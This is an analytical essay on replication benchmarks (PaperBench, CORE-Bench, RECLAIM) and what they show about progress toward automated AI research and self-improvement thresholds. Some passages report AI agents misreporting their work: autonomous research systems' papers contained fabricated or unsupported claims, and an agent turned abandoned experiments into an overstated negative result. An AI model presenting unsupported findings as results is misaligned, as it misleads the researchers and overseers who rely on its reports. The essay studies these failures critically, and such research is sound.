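The card for GPT-5.2-Codex, dated 18 December 2025, is the last in this series with a PaperBench score. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and tested its potential for self-improvement with only two benchmarks, Monorepo-Bench and OPQA. In Monorepo-Bench, an agent has to reproduce changes that engineers made to a large internal code base. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex on Monorepo-Bench and slightly lower on OPQA.

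Losing PaperBench made it harder to tell whether progress in research engineering had slowed or had continued without the two remaining tests detecting it. The suite that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 has no replication benchmark either.

### Independent PaperBench results from 2026

Chen and colleagues name the scaffold and the judge, which makes their scores easier to interpret. GLM-5's 11-point gain from BasicAgent to AiScientist comes entirely from the scaffold. In BasicAgent, GLM-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less than two points apart, even though GLM-5 had twice as long. Most of the difference between GLM-5's 33.7% in AiScientist and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% in 2025 therefore does not come from a better model.

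Models may have kept getting better at rebuilding papers despite this result. o3-mini graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts, while GPT-5.4 graded GLM-5's, so a real improvement could have been hidden if GPT-5.4 was the stricter judge. Regrading some of the 2025 attempts with GPT-5.4 would show whether that happened. GLM-5 is an open-weight model, and the strongest proprietary models of 2026 might have scored higher in the same scaffold.

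GPT-5.5 scored 29.5% in Codex, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.2-Codex scored above 40%. This drop of more than ten points probably has little to do with the models. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on all 20 papers, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on only ten. Leaving out the papers with large datasets may have made OpenAI's version easier, and OpenAI's unnamed judge may have been more lenient.

### Why the record does not give a rate of progress

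The apparent speed of progress on PaperBench depends heavily on which two scores one picks.

| From | To | Gain | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 8.5 points | Less than 1 point a month |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 15 points | Just under 4 points a month |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 16 points | Almost 5 points a month |

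An agent that scores 40% would take more than three years to reach 80% at the slowest of these rates, and less than nine months at the fastest. Dating Starace and colleagues' score by the model's release instead of by publication makes the slowest rate even slower. They published their results in April 2025, but the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they tested came out in October 2024.

The second row is the best of the three because the known settings match. It supports the claim that OpenAI's models improved substantially on ten papers during the autumn of 2025. But it covers only four months and relies on one second-hand score and one implied score, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

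An outside evaluator could repair much of the record at moderate cost by running GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the newest available model on all 20 papers with the same scaffold and judge. GPT-5.5 cost about $33 per paper in Codex, and the original judge cost $66 per paper. At those prices, one pass through the benchmark would cost about $2,000 per model, or $8,000 for all four, plus any separate charge for GPUs. The evaluator would have to do this while OpenAI still offers the older models.

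### CORE-Bench Hard from launch to saturation

The record for rerunning released code also has breaks, but the rise is large enough to survive them.

| Date | Scaffold | Tasks and grading | Settings | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CORE-Agent | Original 45 tasks, automatic | No reasoning setting | GPT-4o 22% |
| 2025 | CORE-Agent | Original 45 tasks, automatic | Better of two reasoning settings | Opus 4.1 51.1%, Sonnet 4.5 44.4%, Opus 4.5 42.2%, Sonnet 4 33.3% |
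| December 2025 | Claude Code | Original 45 tasks, automatic | One run per model | Opus 4.5 77.8%, Sonnet 4.5 62.2%, Sonnet 4 46.7%, Opus 4.1 42.2% |
| December 2025 | Claude Code | 44 tasks, corrected by hand | Same run as above | Opus 4.5 95.5% |
| June 2026 | CORE-Agent | Version 1.1, 39 tasks | Up to five hours per task | Opus 4.6 100%, Opus 4.5 82.1%, GPT-5.4 51.3% |
| June 2026 | Codex CLI | Version 1.1, 39 tasks | 45 minutes per task | GPT-5.3-Codex 97.4%, GPT-5.4 97.4% |

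The highest score rose from 22% to 51.1%, then to 77.8%, 95.5% and 100%. At least three of these four increases involved a change to the scaffold, the tasks or the grading. The increase from 77.8% to 95.5% involved no new model.

These changes cannot explain the whole rise, however. GPT-4o solved about ten of the original 45 tasks. If a manual check had also credited it with all nine tasks that the December 2025 check found faulty, it would have scored about 19 out of 45, or 42%. The largest gap between scaffolds in these results is 46 points, between GPT-5.4's scores in Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, and part of that gap may come from higher reasoning effort in Codex CLI. Adding all 46 points to GPT-4o's score would bring it to about 88%, still below Opus 4.5's corrected 95.5%.

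Both assumptions are very generous to GPT-4o. It often got stuck installing software, so the grader would seldom have had a correct answer to reject. A better scaffold would probably have helped it less than it helped GPT-5.4. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from better models.

The four original scores in Claude Code are a better basis for estimating a rate, because the scaffold, tasks and grader were the same for all four models. Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, solved 21 tasks, and Opus 4.5, released in November, solved 35, a gain of 31 percentage points in six months. The improvement was uneven, since Opus 4.1, released between them, solved only 19. Anthropic makes all four models and the scaffold, so the rate may not hold for other companies' models.

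### ReproBAIT and the newest models

SecureBio, an organisation that supplies virology questions for OpenAI's safety tests, has its own replication benchmark, ReproBAIT. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on it and a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. This three-point gap is weak evidence that the newer model is better. If a benchmark had 100 tasks and each model attempted each task once, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points either way.

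The tables do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, or any Claude model after Opus 4.6. These models' scores on other kinds of tests cannot replace the missing results, because a model can score very differently even on two replication benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.5 is close to the maximum score on ReproBAIT but earned less than a third of the available credit on PaperBench.

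## Judging how far the results bear on automated research

The best agents can now rerun tidy released code almost without error, and they have become better at rebuilding papers too. To conclude from this that AI will soon automate AI research, a forecaster has to accept several claims:

1. The rise in scores comes mainly from better models, not from changes to the scaffold, tasks or grader.
2. Agents that do well on a benchmark's papers also do well on other papers.
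3. Their skill saves researchers time.
4. Agents can also do the work that replication leaves out, such as deciding what to test and when to give up on an idea.
5. Faster research work at an AI company makes its models improve faster.

The published scores support the claim about better models. The support is strong for CORE-Bench, but the PaperBench scores cover only a few months. The other four claims need evidence from outside the series. Even if each of the four has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole argument has only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). That figure isn't a forecast of automated research, which could arrive by another route even if one of the claims fails.

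### Papers outside the benchmark

RECLAIM is a useful test of whether success carries over, because its papers are recent and its builders checked only that the authors' files were available, not that the code worked. The table shows the best result in each tier, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Tier | Best agent | Papers reproduced | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 26% to 58% |
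| Retrain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, level with Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 33 (27%) | 15% to 44% |
| Reimplement | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) | 7% to 31% |

Different models produced the 41% and the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, so the gap does not establish that success fails to carry over. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, so theirs are not frontier scores, and the strongest closed models might do much better. RECLAIM's tasks are also harder for an agent than CORE-Bench's. Running GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on the 34 Run papers would help to separate the effect of the models from that of the tasks. This would cost about $400 at RECLAIM's average price, though GPT-5.4's tokens would probably add to that.

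The errors are more informative than the rates. A language model read the transcripts and gave each run one label.

| What happened | Runs out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The agent ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| It reproduced the result | 72 |
| It rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper | 63 |
| It ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| It measured the wrong released file | 38 |
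| It failed before producing any number | 31 |
| It could not install or build the software | 24 |
| It never started an experiment | 13 |
| It reported a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions, but one of them carries the label for a wrong file.)

Rebuilding a method involves many small decisions that the paper may not mention. A mistake in any of them may show up only as a final number that is somewhat off, and by then the agent can't tell where the mistake is. The agents that succeeded checked a component against a result reported in the paper before using GPU time on the full experiment. For example, if a paper gives the accuracy of the unmodified model, an agent can confirm that its own copy scores the same before adding the new method.

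Released code can cause different mistakes. For seven papers, the released model card or configuration file gives a different setting from the paper, so an agent that relies on the file may measure the wrong thing. The two weaker agents more often rebuilt methods without checking them, but the two stronger ones measured the wrong file just as often. As models improve, some of these errors may therefore disappear much sooner than others.

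Salunkhe and colleagues also report that 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' own starting script, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. Most of this gap comes from the Reimplement tier, where there is no such script and success is rare. Without that tier, about 97% of successes and between 77% and 89% of failures used the script. Using it may still help, but much less than it appears to from the raw figures.

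Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU allowance on average, so a larger allowance would have helped few of them succeed. An agent that does not notice its result is wrong has no reason to keep working. Salunkhe and colleagues point to similar behaviour in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing what it does. In MirrorCode, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half its token allowance. Stopping early would matter even more in original research, where an agent has no published number to aim for.

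### Time saved for researchers

A capable agent can still waste a researcher's time if checking its work takes longer than doing the job by hand. Nadgir and colleagues tested this with 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Five evaluators each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, for 50 sessions in total. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI. The researchers randomised which papers each person did with the agent and capped every session at three hours.

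Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent (p = 0.002). The real ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the evaluator only had to start the agent, which then finished by itself. The evaluator could have done other work while it ran, so the saving in human attention may be larger than the saving in time.

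Evaluators said the agent helped set up the software in all 25 sessions and run the code in 23. The agent was also more persistent than people. In the researchers' analysis of the logs, agents at least partly resolved 112 of the 114 obstacles they ran into, while people left 11 of their 60 unresolved.

The evaluators had all co-written the study, which may have biased the result. They also had no verified answers to compare with, so their timings counted quick results even when those results were wrong. The machine learning papers had won awards, and the researchers chose only papers whose code should run in under 45 minutes. Many researchers already use AI tools, so an agent would save them less time than it saved people who worked without them.

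The study therefore supports the claim that agents speed up rerunning papers like these. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on rebuilding papers, where agents make more mistakes and a person would have more to check.

### New research questions

Rerunning and rebuilding both start from a question that somebody has already answered. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

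Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 of credit for calls to the model and further credit for GPUs. It handled the engineering without help, repairing faulty GPU machines, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting the results. Nine of the 11 colleagues of the researchers who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People helped in other ways by patching a bug in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing.

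The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents went wrong after the first setbacks. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours because of small tests, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from the evidence.

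The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent, like the RECLAIM agents that left GPU time unused.

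Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and most of the same problems appeared. This agent did spend its $3,000, but in just over two days and mostly on small experiments, which left little for the promising ones. The failures are therefore unlikely to come only from OpenClaw or from one company's model.

Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the weak negative result. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, and the team plans to repeat it with newer models. The study is good evidence that engineering skill did not come with research judgement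 in mid-2026, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

Agents' judgement is harder to assess because they already produce papers that look finished. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a benchmark of 45 manuscripts from six autonomous research systems. Automated reviewers accepted ten, but human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. Outsiders often lack the means to check such work. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

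Open-ended judgement may also matter less than it seems. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on it. Agents have beaten human baselines at speeding up the training of small language models, a task where every attempt gets a clear score. If most progress comes from improving measurable quantities like this, AI companies could speed up their research a great deal with agents that could not produce a paper NeurIPS would accept.

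### What AI companies measure themselves

AI's effect on its own development is easiest to measure inside the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls reproducing research "a prerequisite" for original research and cites rising scores on CORE-Bench, but says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal figures in September 2026.

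Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5.

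Agents can lead 26% of research tasks without making research 26% faster. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month by hand, then has agents lead 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Agents lead 35 of the 135 tasks, or 26%, but the team's own workload is the same, and the extra tasks may have been worth little. The index might handle such cases well, but outsiders cannot tell because Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

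OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. Replication benchmarks test something close to this, because somebody else has already defined the task.

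OpenAI also reported that by August its agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents had put in less effort than people did, so their effort relative to human effort more than tripled in about two months. Research output is unlikely to have grown nearly that fast, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers had gained both more computing power and better agents, so the two effects are hard to separate.

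Measures of completed tasks are more useful. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, according to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes a November update in which agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Because success rates vary so much between types of task, the average depends heavily on which tasks OpenAI includes.

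All these figures are self-reported, and the companies have reasons to want them high or low, since rapid automation may appeal to investors but not to regulators. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic staff on their use of the company's models provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff. These evaluators could check a random sample of the tasks labelled AL4, which would help more than another self-reported percentage.

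### Ruling a safety threshold in or out

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's system cards describe as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer. Such an engineer could rerun most released code and rebuild at least part of a paper, so a model that can do neither is probably below the threshold. A model that can do both may still be unable to do other parts of the job, such as working in a huge code base, choosing between designs or noticing that an experiment is pointless.

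A made-up example shows how uneven the evidence is. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% belief that a new model is at the High level. A model at that level would get a low score only 5% of the time, and a weaker model would get one 60% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model is at the High level is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.60) = 0.02, or 2%.

After a high score it rises to 37%, which is a good reason to investigate further but far from proof.

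This reasoning depends on good *elicitation*, meaning that the evaluator has got the model to do about as well as it can. With a poor scaffold, a model at the High level might score low 50% of the time, and a weaker one 80%. A low score would then leave a 14% probability that the model is at the High level, seven times the earlier figure. GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent is a real example of this problem.

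Spending in benchmark runs can also be unrealistically low. By August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending over $600 a day on them, according to Help Net Security. The RECLAIM agents used less than $3 of tokens per paper on average. Their models are much cheaper than OpenAI's, but the gap is still a reason to test a model with far more tokens, and to tell it to continue when it stops early, before treating a low score as reassuring.

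Outside evaluators may not have access to the abilities they want to rule out. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited what it could do in frontier AI research. A low score for a restricted public model is weak evidence about the version the company uses internally.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a low score. The best human attempts on PaperBench averaged 41.4%, so a model that scores 35% is not clearly below an engineer's level. RECLAIM has no human baseline. Even a model well below the threshold can matter, because AI could speed up research substantially before it automates research fully. METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking this possibility.

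### What a forecaster can extrapolate

A forecaster can reasonably extend a series of scores by one or two model generations if the conditions stay fixed and scores on the benchmark can still rise. The forecast should be a range and cover only the same kind of task. The cost of each success is also worth projecting; on RECLAIM it was $66 per confirmed reproduction.

Progress on larger experiments needs to be estimated separately. RECLAIM's agents almost always failed on the papers with the largest GPU allowance, even though they used just 6.2% of it. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are more complex as well as more compute-intensive. Training a frontier model takes even more compute, so a trend based mostly on small experiments may not apply to it.

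The effect on the speed of research also needs a separate estimate, because agents speed up only part of a researcher's work. If that part takes up a share f of the researcher's time and agents make it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose reproducing and running experiments takes 30% of a researcher's time, and agents make all of it 2.11 times as fast, as in the study of rerunning. The researcher then works about 1.19 times as fast overall, and would work only 1.43 times as fast even if the agents took no time at all. If the share were 60%, these overall speed-ups would be 1.46 and 2.5. Replication benchmarks can help to estimate how much agents speed up experiments, but the share of time spent on experiments has to come from records of how researchers spend their time. That share can also change, because faster experiments encourage researchers to run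 more of them.

Predicting how much models will improve when researchers work faster also requires estimates of how far computing power limits progress and how quickly agents gain judgement. The studies by Nadgir and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues are early attempts to measure effects that replication scores miss, and both would be worth repeating with each new generation of models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to forecast automated AI research, and that most of what is known comes from patchy voluntary disclosures by companies. For now, a forecaster should give wide ranges for these quantities and keep them separate from the trend in replication scores.
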